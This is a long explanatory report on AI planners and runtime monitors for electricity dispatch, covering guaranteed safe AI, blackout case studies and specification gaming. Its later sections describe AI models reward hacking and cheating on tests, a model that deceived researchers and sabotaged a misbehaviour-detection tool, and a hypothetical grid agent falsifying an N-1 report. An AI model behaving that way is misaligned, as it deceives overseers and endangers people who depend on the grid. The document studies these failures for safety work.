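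The agents were more careful than Xia had expected. Without a monitor, they checked the independent meters in at least 89% of runs, and falsified measurements alone caused no violations in 174 unsafe requests. A planted note saying that verification was unnecessary led to three violations, and errors in the records led to five more. The monitor prevented seven of these eight violations and caused no new ones.

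Because they were cautious, the agents also allowed only 68% to 76% of the requested power when the data were correct and the request was safe. A simple script that proposed every request in full, with the monitor checking it, allowed 96%. A less cautious planner with a good monitor may therefore be more useful to a grid operator than a cautious planner alone, which is close to what the first camp claims.

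A second experiment gave Haiku and Sonnet the monitor's check as an optional tool. Haiku used it in 93% of runs and Sonnet in all of them. Making the check compulsory didn't reduce violations, which went from 10 to 12 for Haiku and from 11 to 14 for Sonnet, differences small enough to be chance. Almost all of these violations came from actions that the check had wrongly approved. A script that never used the check voluntarily went from 72 violations to none when the check became compulsory, but it then released no power. Compulsory checks therefore matter most for planners that would otherwise skip them, and making planners that already check their actions safer requires a more accurate check.

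## Whether the model behind a guarantee can be accurate enough

Every proof described so far has the form "the system is safe if the model holds". Let *M* be the set of runs that the model permits and *R* the set of runs that the real grid can produce. Each proof shows that every run in *M* satisfies the safety property, so the real grid also satisfies it if every run in *R* is in *M*.

The model must allow for everything that could happen, but it doesn't have to predict what will. A model in which demand may rise by up to 20 MW in five minutes is a poor forecast, but a proof based on it holds as long as demand stays within that limit.

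### Margins for known errors

In the two-line example, the shield approves a transfer of 130 MW because it uses a model in which each generator can change its output by 10 MW per step. Suppose the generators can actually change by only 8 MW. If a line fails, the other carries 130 MW, then 122, then 114, and in the fourth step it still carries 106, which exceeds its limit. The highest safe transfer is 124 MW, so the shield has approved an unsafe dispatch even though its calculation was correct for the model it used.

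Engineers who suspect a slower response can put the slower figure into the model. If *r* is the slowest response they allow for, in MW per step, and *m* is the largest possible error in the measured transfer, the shield should accept a measured transfer of at most

100 + 3r − m

Each megawatt of margin costs $30 an hour, the difference in price between the two generators. With exact measurements, the costs are:

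| Slowest response in the model | Highest transfer | Cost per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 10 MW per step | 130 MW | $5,100 |
| 8 MW per step | 124 MW | $5,280 |
| 5 MW per step | 115 MW | $5,550 |
| No response | 100 MW | $6,000 |

If the measured transfer may also be wrong by 2 MW, the limit in the second row falls to 122 MW and the cost rises to $5,340.

Errors grow as the monitor looks further ahead. Here an error of 2 MW per step becomes 6 MW over three steps, and would become 24 MW over an hour. Wabersich and Zeilinger's filter tightens its limits further at each later step for the same reason.

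Finding the bound is harder. Suppose engineers set it to the slowest of 50 recorded responses. If the next response comes from the same conditions, the chance that it is slower than all 50 is 1 in 51, or about 2%. But the bound matters most after a sudden line failure, perhaps on the hottest day of the year, and the 50 records may contain nothing like that.

A planner can also make model errors more harmful than they would be by chance. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that optimisation tends to favour actions whose results the model predicts too optimistically. Suppose a model overestimates the limits of five power lines by 5 MW and underestimates those of five others by the same amount. Its average error is zero, but a planner that loads every line up to its estimated limit will overload the first five. Engineers therefore need a bound on the model's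 worst error.

### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, make the most ambitious case for relying on models. Their co-authors include the well-known AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. They want a safety-critical AI system to come with a quantitative guarantee, which they build from three components:

- A world model describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings.
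- A safety specification describes which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier produces a certificate that the system meets the specification in that world model, and other people can check the certificate.

The shield in the two-line example is a small instance. Its world model contains the two lines and the generators, its specification is the limit on overloads, and the backward calculation does the verifier's work. (Dalrymple and colleagues use "safety" for the most important requirements of any kind, so their specifications can go beyond safety properties in Alpern and Schneider's sense.)

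The guarantee can be a proof that covers every input, an upper bound on the probability of a violation, or an estimate that approaches such a bound with more computation. The verifier can also use several world models at once. If engineers can't decide whether the generators can ramp 8 or 10 MW per step, the verifier can check a dispatch against both models and approve at most 124 MW.

Dalrymple and colleagues begin their argument for the approach with the limits of testing. Testers may miss a serious failure, and a system's surroundings may change after the tests end. Human drivers, for instance, might drive more aggressively around self-driving cars once they get used to them. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release. Dalrymple and colleagues compare this with bridge building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the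 1870s collapsed within the decade. A deeper theory of structures later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade.

The comparison is encouraging for dispatch, where the physics of lines and generators is also well understood. But the definition of guaranteed safe AI requires the world model to cover every potential future effect that matters to the specification. For a grid, those effects include the behaviour of equipment the operator doesn't own and may not be able to see. Where possible, the model should also err on the side of permitting too much.

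### ARIA's change of course

ARIA, a British government research agency, funded this idea through its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme, with Dalrymple as the programme's first director. The programme began in mid-2024 and runs until the end of 2027. It originally planned to develop mathematical tools, machine learning that would use those tools, and applications in fields such as energy networks. Its grid projects include SAGEflex and SAINTES.

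The plan started to change in November 2025. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) says that ARIA stopped the machine-learning part shortly before applications closed because general AI models had improved faster than Dalrymple expected. He thought many of the abilities the programme meant to fund would soon arrive anyway. ARIA moved that part's £18 million to the tools and widened their purpose from controlling physical systems to software, hardware and other areas.

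In 2026 ARIA also dropped a planned second round of funding for applications to physical systems and made cybersecurity the main focus instead. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, first-round projects will continue to their scheduled end, and a few may get extensions. The latest call, open on a rolling basis, funds teams that build security-critical software with machine-checked proofs. A separate team then attacks each system.

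The revised plan of May 2026 comes from Nora Ammann, who has taken over as director. In *Safeguarded AI*, she gives a further reason for the new direction. The original programme hoped to build a consensus that powerful AI should act only through a verified "gatekeeper", but timely international agreement on this now looks less likely. Energy remains a later ambition, and the plan lists dispatch among possible applications. It also describes a design that combines a main controller, a monitor and a backup, with a certificate for the behaviour of all three together.

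None of these reasons involves a failed grid project, so the change is not evidence against guarantees for grids. But the change means that a larger round of demonstrations on physical systems won't happen as planned. Accurate models are also easier to obtain in cybersecurity, because a program's instructions have exact definitions. Ammann cites the seL4 microkernel, a verified core for operating systems, which withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a manned helicopter. That success is weak evidence of how well anyone can model a generator's response to a fault.

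### Objections and replies

Critics doubt that anyone can build a sound model of a complicated setting that still permits useful actions. Supporters of guaranteed safe AI reply that a model can be sound without being exact. For example, it might give only an upper limit of 50 degrees for a temperature, and a proof could rely on that limit without using the exact value. The two-line example gives some support to both sides. A model that allows for generators not responding at all still permits a transfer of 100 MW, but one that allows for both lines failing permits no action, because B's own generator can't supply all the demand. How cautious a model can be while still permitting useful actions depends on how much spare equipment the grid has.

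Supporters also propose comparing measurements with the model's predictions while the system runs, and switching to a trusted backup if the two diverge. Critics like these checks but say a real guarantee would make them pointless. This is a fair objection to the word "guarantee" but a weak one to the design, because the proof holds only under certain conditions and it makes sense to check them.

A more practical worry is that the check may come too late. If the monitor in the two-line example detects during ordinary dispatch that the generators move only 8 MW per step, it can lower the transfer from 130 to 124 MW in a single step, before any line fails. But if the generators slow down only in an emergency, the monitor can't detect this until a line has failed, and the remaining line will then exceed its limit whatever the monitor does.

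Critics and supporters also disagree about how far ahead a proof must cover. Proving safety over a long period is difficult because errors accumulate, but supporters answer that covering a short period is enough if the proof shows that a backup controller can still recover the system. The system then needs a new proof before the old one expires. This works well for the F-16 and the microgrid inverter described earlier. On a large grid, it depends on having a backup that works against the specific danger that arises.

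Critics also object that supporters use well-understood, closed systems to argue that guarantees are feasible, but powerful general-purpose AI to argue that they are necessary. They ask, for instance, how anyone would write a sound model of human psychology. Dispatch is mostly the kind of system for which guarantees are feasible, so a successful guarantee for dispatch would provide little evidence that one is possible for a general-purpose assistant.

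Some critics say they will believe in the approach when they see it working. Supporters point to existing uses of formal methods in aviation and railways, and expect AI to make models and proofs much easier to produce. That would remove one obstacle, since a proof that a neural network keeps a grid stable may be too hard to find by hand, but it wouldn't make the proof's assumptions more accurate. Ammann recognises this and expects trust to rest increasingly on the specifications and assumptions, which people would still need to audit carefully.

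### Models and real grid failures

Blackouts are a hard test of grid models, because investigators can compare what operators and planners assumed with what the grid did. Each of the following events would have broken an assumption that a monitor relies on, although AI did not cause any of them.

#### The 2003 North American blackout

On the afternoon of 14 August 2003, the alarm software at FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility, stopped working without its operators noticing. The regional coordinator had a state estimator, a program that combines measurements into a consistent picture of the grid, but it was unavailable for much of the afternoon because it lacked the correct status of lines that had gone out of service. Within about 40 minutes, three of FirstEnergy's high-voltage lines sagged into trees and disconnected. The joint US-Canadian investigation found that all three were carrying less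 than their rated limits, and that the first was carrying less than half its limit.

A monitor using the same data would have checked commands against an outdated picture of the grid. Better data wouldn't have been enough, because any monitor described so far would accept a line at half its rating (a loading ratio of 0.5). The rating was valid only if the trees beneath the line were short enough, and nobody's equations included that condition. The causes were failed tools, overgrown trees and poor communication, and no AI was involved.

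#### The Iberian blackout of April 2025

Spain and Portugal lost power on 28 April 2025. The *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) from ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's transmission grid operators, describes the blackout as Europe's most severe in over 20 years and the first caused by excessive voltage. More than 50 million people lost electricity, according to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*.

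Power plants can hold voltage down by absorbing reactive power. Many Spanish wind and solar plants absorbed it in fixed proportion to their output, regardless of the voltage. When their output fell, they absorbed less, and the voltage rose. The high voltage then disconnected other plants, which stopped absorbing reactive power too.

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12:03 to 12:22 | Power flows oscillate twice. Operators reduce exports and reconnect lines, which calms the oscillations but raises voltage |
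| From 12:32:00 | Large renewable plants reduce output by about 500 MW, and voltage rises |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnects, taking 355 MW of generation with it |
| 12:33:16 | Plants near Badajoz producing 727 MW disconnect |
| 12:33:17 to 12:33:18 | Another 928 MW disconnects in several provinces |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal begin to lose synchronism with the rest of Europe |
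| 12:33:24 | The last link to France disconnects |

Operators had calculated that morning that the grid was secure under the N-1 rule, the trade site Digital Substation reports. But a single cause, high voltage, then disconnected many plants within seconds. A shield whose model allowed only one failure in the environment would not have covered this sequence, and the usual linear dispatch equations could not have shown the danger because they leave out voltage.

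Adding voltage to the model would have helped only if the data were accurate. Spain allowed its 400 kV grid to operate at up to 435 kV, and some plants were required to stay connected only up to that voltage. Other plants disconnected below the level the rules required because their protection settings were wrong. Operators also couldn't see most rooftop solar systems, some of which switched off as voltage rose. The expert panel's simulations indicate that larger reserves of reactive power could have prevented the cascade. A monitor could have enforced such reserves, but calculating the right amount would have required data on the voltage at which each plant would actually disconnect.

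The grid's own fallback, automatic load shedding, worked as intended, but it was designed for a different emergency, in which generation runs short and frequency falls. Disconnecting customers reduces the load on lines, and lightly loaded lines tend to raise voltage. EPRI's *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026), which the utilities Iberdrola and Endesa sponsored, notes that such schemes can sometimes make an overvoltage worse. A monitor that used load shedding as its fallback would have had the same problem.

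Speed was also a problem. Operators made more than a hundred manual switching actions that affected voltage that morning, but according to EPRI, automated security tools typically run every five or ten minutes. The final collapse took about 90 seconds, so a monitor that checked each five-minute dispatch might not have run during it.

According to the part of the final report reproduced in *Informe final sobre el apagón del 28-04-2025 en España y Portugal (ENTSO-E)* (2026), voltage in Spain was more than 10% above its standard level for 16 seconds before the blackout. Europe's scale for classifying incidents counts a voltage violation only after 30 seconds. That threshold is for reporting, but a monitor that used it in a voltage rule would have recorded no violation before the blackout.

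EPRI found that high voltage had often disconnected generators and customers in Spain before that day. The panel recommends investigating every unexpected disconnection in normal operation, which would reveal wrong settings before they could contribute to a cascade. Such investigations would make the kind of comparison between model and measurement that supporters of guaranteed safe AI have in mind, but over months instead of seconds.

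The panel found many interacting causes, none of them an AI system. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* adds that the technology for the recommended remedies already exists. Most of the missing facts could therefore have been collected and included in a model.

#### A Czech line failure

A smaller incident in the Czech Republic came closer to the two-line example. ENTSO-E's *4 July 2025 grid incident in the Czech Republic* (2026) describes how a broken wire disconnected a 400 kV line. Within minutes, generation in one part of the grid fell unexpectedly and overloads on other lines grew. A shield that relies on generators to relieve the remaining lines after a failure works only if their output changes in the right direction. If it can instead make the overload worse, even the 100 MW limit in the two-line example isn't safe. As in the larger incident, the trigger was mechanical, not a decision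 by an AI system.

#### Large computing loads

Customers can be as hard to model as power plants. Since 2022, NERC has analysed numerous events in which data centres and similar sites disconnected from the grid, causing losses of demand that planning studies had not predicted. NERC's *Agenda Board of Trustees Meeting* (2026) contains a draft Level 3 alert, scheduled for 4 May 2026, on how to deal with such events. Level 3 alerts set out actions that NERC considers essential. Grid companies have to report their progress, but the alert itself doesn't oblige them to act.

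The draft asks planners to collect details that their models often lack, such as how fast a site's demand can change, at what voltage its protection disconnects it, and when it will reconnect. It also asks them to study failures that could disconnect many sites at once, and asks the owners of transmission lines to install recorders that capture how sites behave during disturbances.

In the two-line example, suppose a 40 MW data centre in B disconnects when a fault briefly lowers the voltage. The generators now produce 40 MW too much. Each can cut its output by only 10 MW per step, so they need two steps, or ten minutes, to remove the surplus through dispatch, and the frequency would rise long before then. The shield did not check for this case because its model assumes constant demand.

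The alert concerns the electrical behaviour of these sites, some of which train AI models. A cryptocurrency mining site could cause the same trouble, and no AI planner was involved in the events.

In all of these cases, the main error was something missing from the model or its data, not a slightly wrong number. A margin for slow generators gives no protection against overgrown trees or unknown relay settings. Proofs are therefore most convincing for properties that depend on a few well-measured quantities, such as the charge in a household's batteries, and least convincing for a cascade that depends on the settings of thousands of devices.

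### When the planner and the monitor share an error

Engineers often reduce risk by adding a second, independent safeguard. If a planner proposes a dangerous command once in 100 cases and a monitor misses one dangerous command in 100, a dangerous command gets through once in 10,000 cases. Dalrymple and colleagues use the same reasoning, which holds only if the failures are independent.

Suppose the planner and the monitor read the same meter, which is dangerously wrong once in 1,000 cases. When it is wrong, the planner proposes an unsafe command and the monitor approves it. The combined failure rate rises to about 11 in 10,000, eleven times the earlier figure. Making the planner or the monitor more reliable would hardly help, because almost all the risk comes from the meter.

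The usual remedy is to give the monitor a separate source of information. In the two-line example, suppose a faulty meter shows a transfer of 130 MW when the real figure is 140 MW. Other meters in B show customers using 180 MW and the local generator producing 40 MW, so 140 MW must be arriving from A. A monitor that reads those meters will find the 10 MW discrepancy.

The monitor still has to choose which figure to use. The higher one is more cautious, so the monitor uses it and lowers the transfer by 10 MW. If the meters in B were the faulty ones, this wastes $300 an hour. Xia's monitor with independent customer meters had a similar drawback, because it rejected some safe requests. A third source would let the monitor use the figure that two sources agree on, provided that the sources don't share a communications network, a clock or a power supply.

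A planner and its monitor can rely on the same model as well as the same meter. If a learned planner trains in a simulator that overstates a line's rating, and the monitor checks commands in the same simulator, the planner may learn to use capacity that doesn't exist, and the monitor will approve those commands. Rafy's monitor made this kind of mistake when real ratings were lower than the simulated ones. Wang and colleagues warn about this in systems where one learned model both proposes and scores actions. They suggest asking whether the evaluator is independent enough of the system it evaluates.

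It is harder to make two models independent than two meters. Two teams may build separate simulators but take the line ratings from the same database, or both leave out rooftop solar because neither has data on it. Comparing a model with measurements of the grid's behavior is a better test than comparing it with another model.

### Many planners on one grid

A monitor's model usually treats everyone else on the grid as part of the environment. That becomes less accurate as other companies adopt planners of their own. Suppose a line has 12 MW of spare capacity, and two companies each want to send another 10 MW over it. Each company's monitor simulates only that company's command, finds that it fits and approves it. The two commands together overload the line by 8 MW.

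A central dispatch program avoids this by setting all outputs together. But many grid decisions are not made centrally. EPRI notes that in Spain, changes to market schedules at the top of the hour had contributed to earlier oscillations because many plants changed output at the same time.

Researchers at RAND, an American research organisation, looked at how the spread of AI might affect such interactions. Tapia, Colbert-Kelley and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Enhanced Decision-Making Capabilities in a Noncooperative Social Welfare Optimization Game*, adapted an existing model in which some operators generate power and others buy it for groups of customers. Each operator pursues its own payoff, but all of them lose when supply and demand don't match. Operators take turns to revise their choices, and the probability that an operator picks action *a* is

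exp(T·u(a)) / Σ exp(T·u(a′))

Here *u*(*a*) is the operator's payoff from *a* given what the others are doing, and the sum runs over all the actions the operator considers. A larger *T* makes the operator more likely to pick the best action. With *T* = 1, the operator is about seven times as likely to pick an action as one whose payoff is 2 lower.

In their simulations, Tapia and colleagues represented AI by giving some operators one of four advantages, rather than by including an actual AI system. The advantages were a wider choice of actions, faster decisions, more reliable communications or a stronger tendency to pick the best action. The researchers ran 50 simulations of 1,000 rounds for each combination of advantage and number of adopters, with up to 12 generators and 12 buyers as adopters.

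Only the wider choice of actions caused problems. Operators without it could consider only actions close to their current one, while adopters could consider any action. Occasionally an adopter made a large, harmful change that the next operator to move often couldn't offset. The more cautious operators acted as a buffer when there were few adopters, but when there were many, the grid tended to settle into a stable state that was much worse for everyone collectively. RAND describes a system that performs well "until a critical mass of AI-enabled operators begins to take hold".

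This is weak evidence about real grids. Tapia and colleagues could not fully reproduce the results of the model they started from, and they present their findings as a reason for further research. They also assumed, rather than measured, the cautious operators' narrow choices. But the simulations illustrate a risk that testing one planner cannot reveal, since early adopters may do well and problems may appear only as others follow.

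Tapia and colleagues suggest limiting the range of actions open to AI-enabled operators, which a monitor could do by capping how far each command may depart from the last. The cap would have to account for how many other operators might change their commands at the same time. If ten companies share a line with 12 MW to spare and can't coordinate, each can safely add only 1.2 MW, even when the other nine plan to add nothing.

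## What happens when part of the objective is not written down

Even a monitor with a perfect model of the grid enforces only the properties that someone wrote down. Within those limits, the planner chooses the plan that scores best on its own objective, which in dispatch mostly means lowering cost. If operators have an objective they didn't write down, they are relying on the cheapest plan happening to protect it.

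Researchers call it reward hacking or specification gaming when a planner earns its reward in a way its designers didn't intend. *AI Finds A Way* (2026), a survey of such cases, distinguishes flawed rewards from missing constraints. Designers fix a flawed reward by changing it and a missing constraint by having a monitor enforce it. The survey describes the boundary as fuzzy, because rewards and constraints define a task together. On a power grid, for example, wear on an old transformer could be a cost in the planner's objective or a limit in the monitor, and the planner and monitor teams may each assume that the other has dealt with it.

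### What dispatch rules can leave out

NERC gives the example of a hospital supplied through a line that has exceeded its limit. A planner that counts only megawatts might clear the violation by disconnecting everyone beyond that line, including the hospital, because it treats a megawatt of hospital demand the same as a megawatt of street lighting.

Some customers are also more likely than others to lose power. Long lines waste more power as heat, so a program that sheds load to minimise losses tends to cut off remote customers first, as *Equity-aware Load Shedding Optimization* (2024) points out. RAND has a similar worry that an AI system might divert power away from older homes, which use energy less efficiently, if doing so improved the grid's overall performance.

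Equipment wear is easy to leave out of the objective because operators often describe it loosely, as in ISO New England's instruction to avoid regular cycling into emergency conditions. The objective can also omit the next day's reserves. If a planner optimises one day at a time and assigns no value to water left in a reservoir at midnight, the cheapest plan may use all of it.

A planner used by a generating company could manipulate the market while keeping every line within its rating. By holding back one cheap plant, it might force the market to use a more expensive one, which would raise the price that the company's other plants receive. RAND's Ismael Arciniegas Rueda, a former energy executive, cites Enron, whose traders manipulated California's electricity market, as a warning of what happens when regulation falls short.

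### Harm inside the permitted limits

In the two-line example, a monitor that checks only the flows at the moment after a line failure permits transfers of up to 150 MW, so a planner that minimises cost sends exactly that much, at $4,500 an hour. The planner has obeyed every rule it was given, but a single line failure can now cause a blackout:

| Time after the failure | Flow on the remaining line |
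|---|---|
| 0 to 5 minutes | 150 MW |
| 5 to 10 minutes | 140 MW |
| 10 to 15 minutes | 130 MW |
| From 15 minutes | 120 MW, with no emergency time left |

Suppose the overheated line then sags into a tree and trips. By this time the generator in B produces only 60 MW, so 120 MW of demand loses power at once. The generator needs another 45 minutes to reach its maximum of 150 MW, and the last 30 MW of demand stays without power until a line returns to service.

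Putting a price on lost power might not prevent this. Customers lose 60 megawatt-hours over those 45 minutes, which costs $210,000 at the penalty of $3,500 per megawatt-hour that Chen and colleagues used. Sending 150 MW instead of 130 saves $600 an hour, or about $5.3 million a year. If such a blackout happened once a year and a line returned after 45 minutes, a planner that weighed the penalty against the savings would still choose 150 MW. Operators follow the N-1 rule because they don't want to make that trade, but this monitor enforces only part of what they mean by the rule.

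### Harm that builds up over many steps

Harm can also accumulate even when every step looks acceptable. A probabilistic shield described earlier limited risk to 10% at each decision but allowed a total risk of 34% over four steps. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a drone that earns reward by hovering near the users it serves, while its battery drains to a dangerous level.

Wildfire shutoffs show how this can happen on a grid. On days of high fire risk, utilities switch off power lines that might start a fire, which leaves some communities without power. *Sharing the Load* (Kody, West and Molzahn, 2022) points out that several combinations of lines may reduce the risk about equally while cutting off different communities. An optimiser that treats each day separately doesn't account for which communities lost power before, so if one combination is slightly better on every high-risk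 day, the same community loses power each time.

Kody and colleagues' optimiser keeps a running tally of the power each place has lost, with older losses counting for less. If yesterday's losses count in full and each earlier day counts for 10% less than the day after it, a town that lost 20 megawatt-hours yesterday and 40 the day before has a tally of 20 + 0.9 × 40 = 56. Each day, the optimiser first finds the best plan without considering fairness. It then solves the problem again with a fairness term based on the tally, while allowing the fire risk to rise by only a small percentage.

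They tested this on a standard test grid with Californian demand and real fire-risk forecasts from 2021. Outages became significantly fairer, with limited effects on the grid as a whole. However, some of the fairness methods could lead the program to cut off power unnecessarily. A program can always make outages more equal by cutting off people who would otherwise have kept their power, so designers must also penalise total losses.

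Keeping a running total of past harm makes that harm part of the current state, which a monitor can check. A risk budget does much the same for a probabilistic shield. The total solves the problem of harm that accumulates over time, provided someone knows which harms to count.

### Requirements that compare many runs

A tally works when the past decisions belong to one long run, but some requirements concern the whole set of runs that a system can produce. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) gave these requirements their name. A property is a set of traces, and a hyperproperty is a set of such sets. One example is a service agreement that promises a certain average response time across all runs. A single slow run does not break the agreement by itself, because faster runs may bring the average back down.

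Monitoring a hyperproperty takes more memory than monitoring one run. According to *The Complexity of Monitoring Hyperproperties* (2021), the monitor has to store the runs it has seen and keep checking the growing collection. If each day is a run and the rule compares every pair of days, a year requires 66,430 comparisons.

Enforcement is even harder. In *Runtime Enforcement of Hyperproperties*, Coenen, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2022) gave a method for enforcing hyperproperties across a known number of parallel runs. They also proved that no algorithm can enforce every hyperproperty in the class they studied when runs arrive one after another without a known limit, as days on a grid do. Their algorithms for this case offer only partial guarantees or cover only safety requirements.

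Designers can avoid much of this difficulty by choosing a fixed period and a specific measure, as in the yearly outage limit described earlier. *Fairness Shields* (2024) does this for decisions that affect two groups. The shield tracks a ratio of two running counts for each group and limits the difference between the ratios at the end of the period. On a grid, the ratio could be the household-hours without power in a district divided by all its household-hours. If one district has lost 2% and another 0.5%, the difference is 1.5 percentage points. *Energy Shields for Fairness* (2026) relaxes the strict limit for each period. Its shields keep outcomes fair with high probability in the short term and guarantee convergence in the long run.

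Reasonable definitions of "fair" conflict. *Optimal Rotational Load Shedding via Bilinear Integer Programming* (2018) compares ways of scheduling planned outages. Giving every zone a one-hour outage in turn cost 465,640 units, 29% more than the cheapest schedule (360,210). Another method cuts about the same amount of power from each zone, so larger zones have fewer outages, which may seem unfair to people in a small zone. A shield could enforce either definition, but somebody still has to choose which one.

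### Why better optimisation makes omissions worse

A planner that didn't optimise would only sometimes choose a harmful action that the rules fail to forbid. In the two-line example, the flawed monitor permits transfers from 30 to 150 MW, but those above 130 MW are dangerous. A planner that picked at random from this range would choose a dangerous transfer one time in six, whereas one that minimises cost does so every time because the cheapest permitted transfer is above 130 MW.

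Moderate optimisation of an incomplete objective can still help. Suppose that using a line's emergency rating for the *n*th hour in a month saves 1,000 − 40*n* dollars but causes 60*n* dollars of wear that the objective leaves out. After nine hours, the operator is $4,500 better off. A planner rewarded only for savings continues to the 24th hour, the last one that saves anything. By then it has saved $12,000 but caused $18,000 of wear, a net loss of $6,000. The planner's score rises with every hour, so the operator cannot use it to tell when to stop.

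Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, studied when this kind of reversal is inevitable. In their model, people care about *L* attributes of the world and always prefer more of each. Their utility is *U*(*s*), where *s* lists the amount of each attribute. Limited resources impose the constraint *C*(*s*) ≤ 0, where *C* rises with every attribute. The planner's objective covers only *J* of the attributes, where *J* < *L*.

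Their first theorem is that if the planner settles on a final state, every attribute missing from its objective ends up at its minimum. The proof is that if a missing attribute were above its minimum, the planner could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise one that is in the objective. This would increase its score, so it couldn't have finished optimising.

That state isn't necessarily terrible, because the minimum may be tolerable. The second theorem gives the conditions under which any incomplete objective eventually leaves people worse off than any level of utility they care to name:

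- For every level *u*, the states that are both feasible and worth at least *u* form a compact set. Roughly, changing the world too far in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable.
- At least one missing attribute can fall far enough.
- The planner keeps improving its score towards the highest value that the constraints allow.

The compactness condition is both necessary and sufficient for the general result. It holds, for instance, when the benefits and resource costs of different attributes add up, each attribute uses at least a fixed amount of resources per unit, and the extra benefit per unit of resources falls towards zero as the attribute grows.

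A monitor weakens the conclusion by limiting how far the planner can degrade the attributes the monitor covers. If it keeps every line below its emergency limit, the planner can sacrifice only so much line capacity. The planner can still push an attribute that nobody listed to its physical minimum, such as a worn-out transformer or an empty reservoir.

The theorem also assumes that every attribute competes for the same resources, which isn't always true in dispatch. When two wildfire plans cost the same and differ only in which town loses power, the choice depends on chance or a small numerical difference, and optimisation doesn't push the planner towards the worse plan. Real dispatch programs also have limited options and frequent human supervision, so utility won't fall forever. The theorem is best read as a warning that a stronger planner tends to sacrifice more of whatever the objective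 and the monitor both leave out.

### Comparing symbolic and learned planners

A symbolic planner exploits a gap as readily as a learned one. With the flawed monitor, an ordinary dispatch program will choose 150 MW and may prove that no permitted dispatch is cheaper. The fairness methods that could cause unnecessary outages were also part of a symbolic optimiser.

A symbolic planner is easier to correct, though. An engineer who asks why it chose 150 MW can trace the choice to the limit on flows after a failure and see that this limit ignores how slowly generators respond. Replacing it with the 130 MW limit corrects every later dispatch. But somebody has to ask first, and a list of constraints doesn't show what is missing from it.

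People can usually read a learned planner's reward, at least if it is a formula, but the trained planner may not have learned to pursue it. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) argues that machine-learning developers too easily assume that training produces a model that satisfies its objective. Limited models, limited data and imperfect training all cause deviations from the objective, even when the objective is right. A learned planner can therefore fail because its reward omits something or because the planner learned to pursue something other than that reward.

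A flawed reward and too little training can produce the same behavior. *Q-Learning Lab* (2026), which teaches reinforcement learning with small simulated worlds, gives agents a reward for falling into a pit. With a reward of 20, jumping in is the best strategy, and all ten training runs learned it. With a reward of 5, avoiding the pit is better, but an undertrained agent still went for the pit because it was nearby. More training would help only in the second case, which *Q-Learning Lab* initially misdiagnosed.

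Engineers can compare a dispatch program's answer with its stated objective. With a learned planner, they would need to solve the same problem another way to find out which failure had occurred. Poor optimisation by the planner might sometimes help, because it may miss the dangerous 150 MW dispatch, but engineers could not rely on that.

Training can also instil goals that nobody stated. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes a harmless example at OpenAI. A learned reward model happened to give higher scores to text that mentioned goblins and similar creatures. Models trained with it mentioned creatures more often, and OpenAI used some of their output to train later models, which became fixated on creatures too.

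Anthropic found a more serious case, according to The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie*. Researchers gave a model hints about how to cheat, then trained it on programming tasks. It learned to cheat, as they expected, but also began to deceive people about its goals. When they asked it to help write code for the safety study, it produced a weakened tool for detecting misbehaviour. Further training made the model behave well in chats but not in programming work.

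A small neural network that outputs generator settings has no obvious way to form a plan like that. The findings matter more for language-model agents that operate grid software, because these agents can write code, read instructions and report on their own work.

### How often trained agents exploit gaps

*Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes how METR, an evaluation organisation, found cheating by OpenAI's o3. METR first inspected unusually high scores on research tasks. It then checked every run in three task families where this had revealed cheating, and found many more attempts, including some that had failed to raise the score. An operator who investigates only suspiciously good results from a planner would miss unsuccessful attempts to exploit a gap in the objective.

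Asking for good behaviour doesn't always work. MIRI reports a test in which a model cheated 80% of the time with the original instructions and 95% of the time when it was also asked to use only methods the task's designer likely intended. In Anthropic's experiment, strictly warning a model during training not to cheat made other misbehaviour more common, while telling it that cheating was allowed made such misbehaviour much less common. The researchers think a model with permission to cheat doesn't learn to associate cheating with deception and sabotage.

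Cheating remained common in 2026. The UK's AI Security Institute checked five leading models for actions in its cybersecurity tests that went outside the permitted scope or broke an explicit rule. All five cheated at least some of the time without being prompted to, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. When asked afterwards, they called the cheating wrong in fewer than half of cases. The institute treats its measured rates as lower bounds because the AI monitor that checked the runs may have missed some cases.

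The newest results differ greatly between models. The security startup Gray Swan measured cheating rates across 25 scenarios. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* gives the lowest rates, and iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* gives the highest. The Center for AI Safety's CheatBench, which IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* describes, found higher rates for some of the same companies' models:

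| Test | Model | Cheating rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan | GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Gray Swan | Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gray Swan | Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gray Swan | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |
| CheatBench | Claude Opus 5.5 | 11% |
| CheatBench | Muse Spark 1.3 | 39% |
| CheatBench | Gemini and DeepSeek | 75% each |
| CheatBench | Grok | 78% |

Opus 5.5 cheated 4.1% of the time in one test and 11% in the other, so these figures depend on the tasks, not just the model. They also don't show what share of dispatches would go wrong, because the tests are built around opportunities to cheat and many dispatches may offer none. If a grid agent met one comparable opportunity a day, a rate of 0.8% would mean about three exploits a year, and 62.8% would mean about 229.

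The results apply most directly to language-model agents with access to grid tools. Suppose such an agent has to produce a report showing that the grid passes its N-1 test. It could leave the difficult failures off the list of those tested instead of finding a safer dispatch. A monitor that recalculated the test from its own list would catch this, but it wouldn't catch a report that favoured one district if nobody had written a rule about districts.

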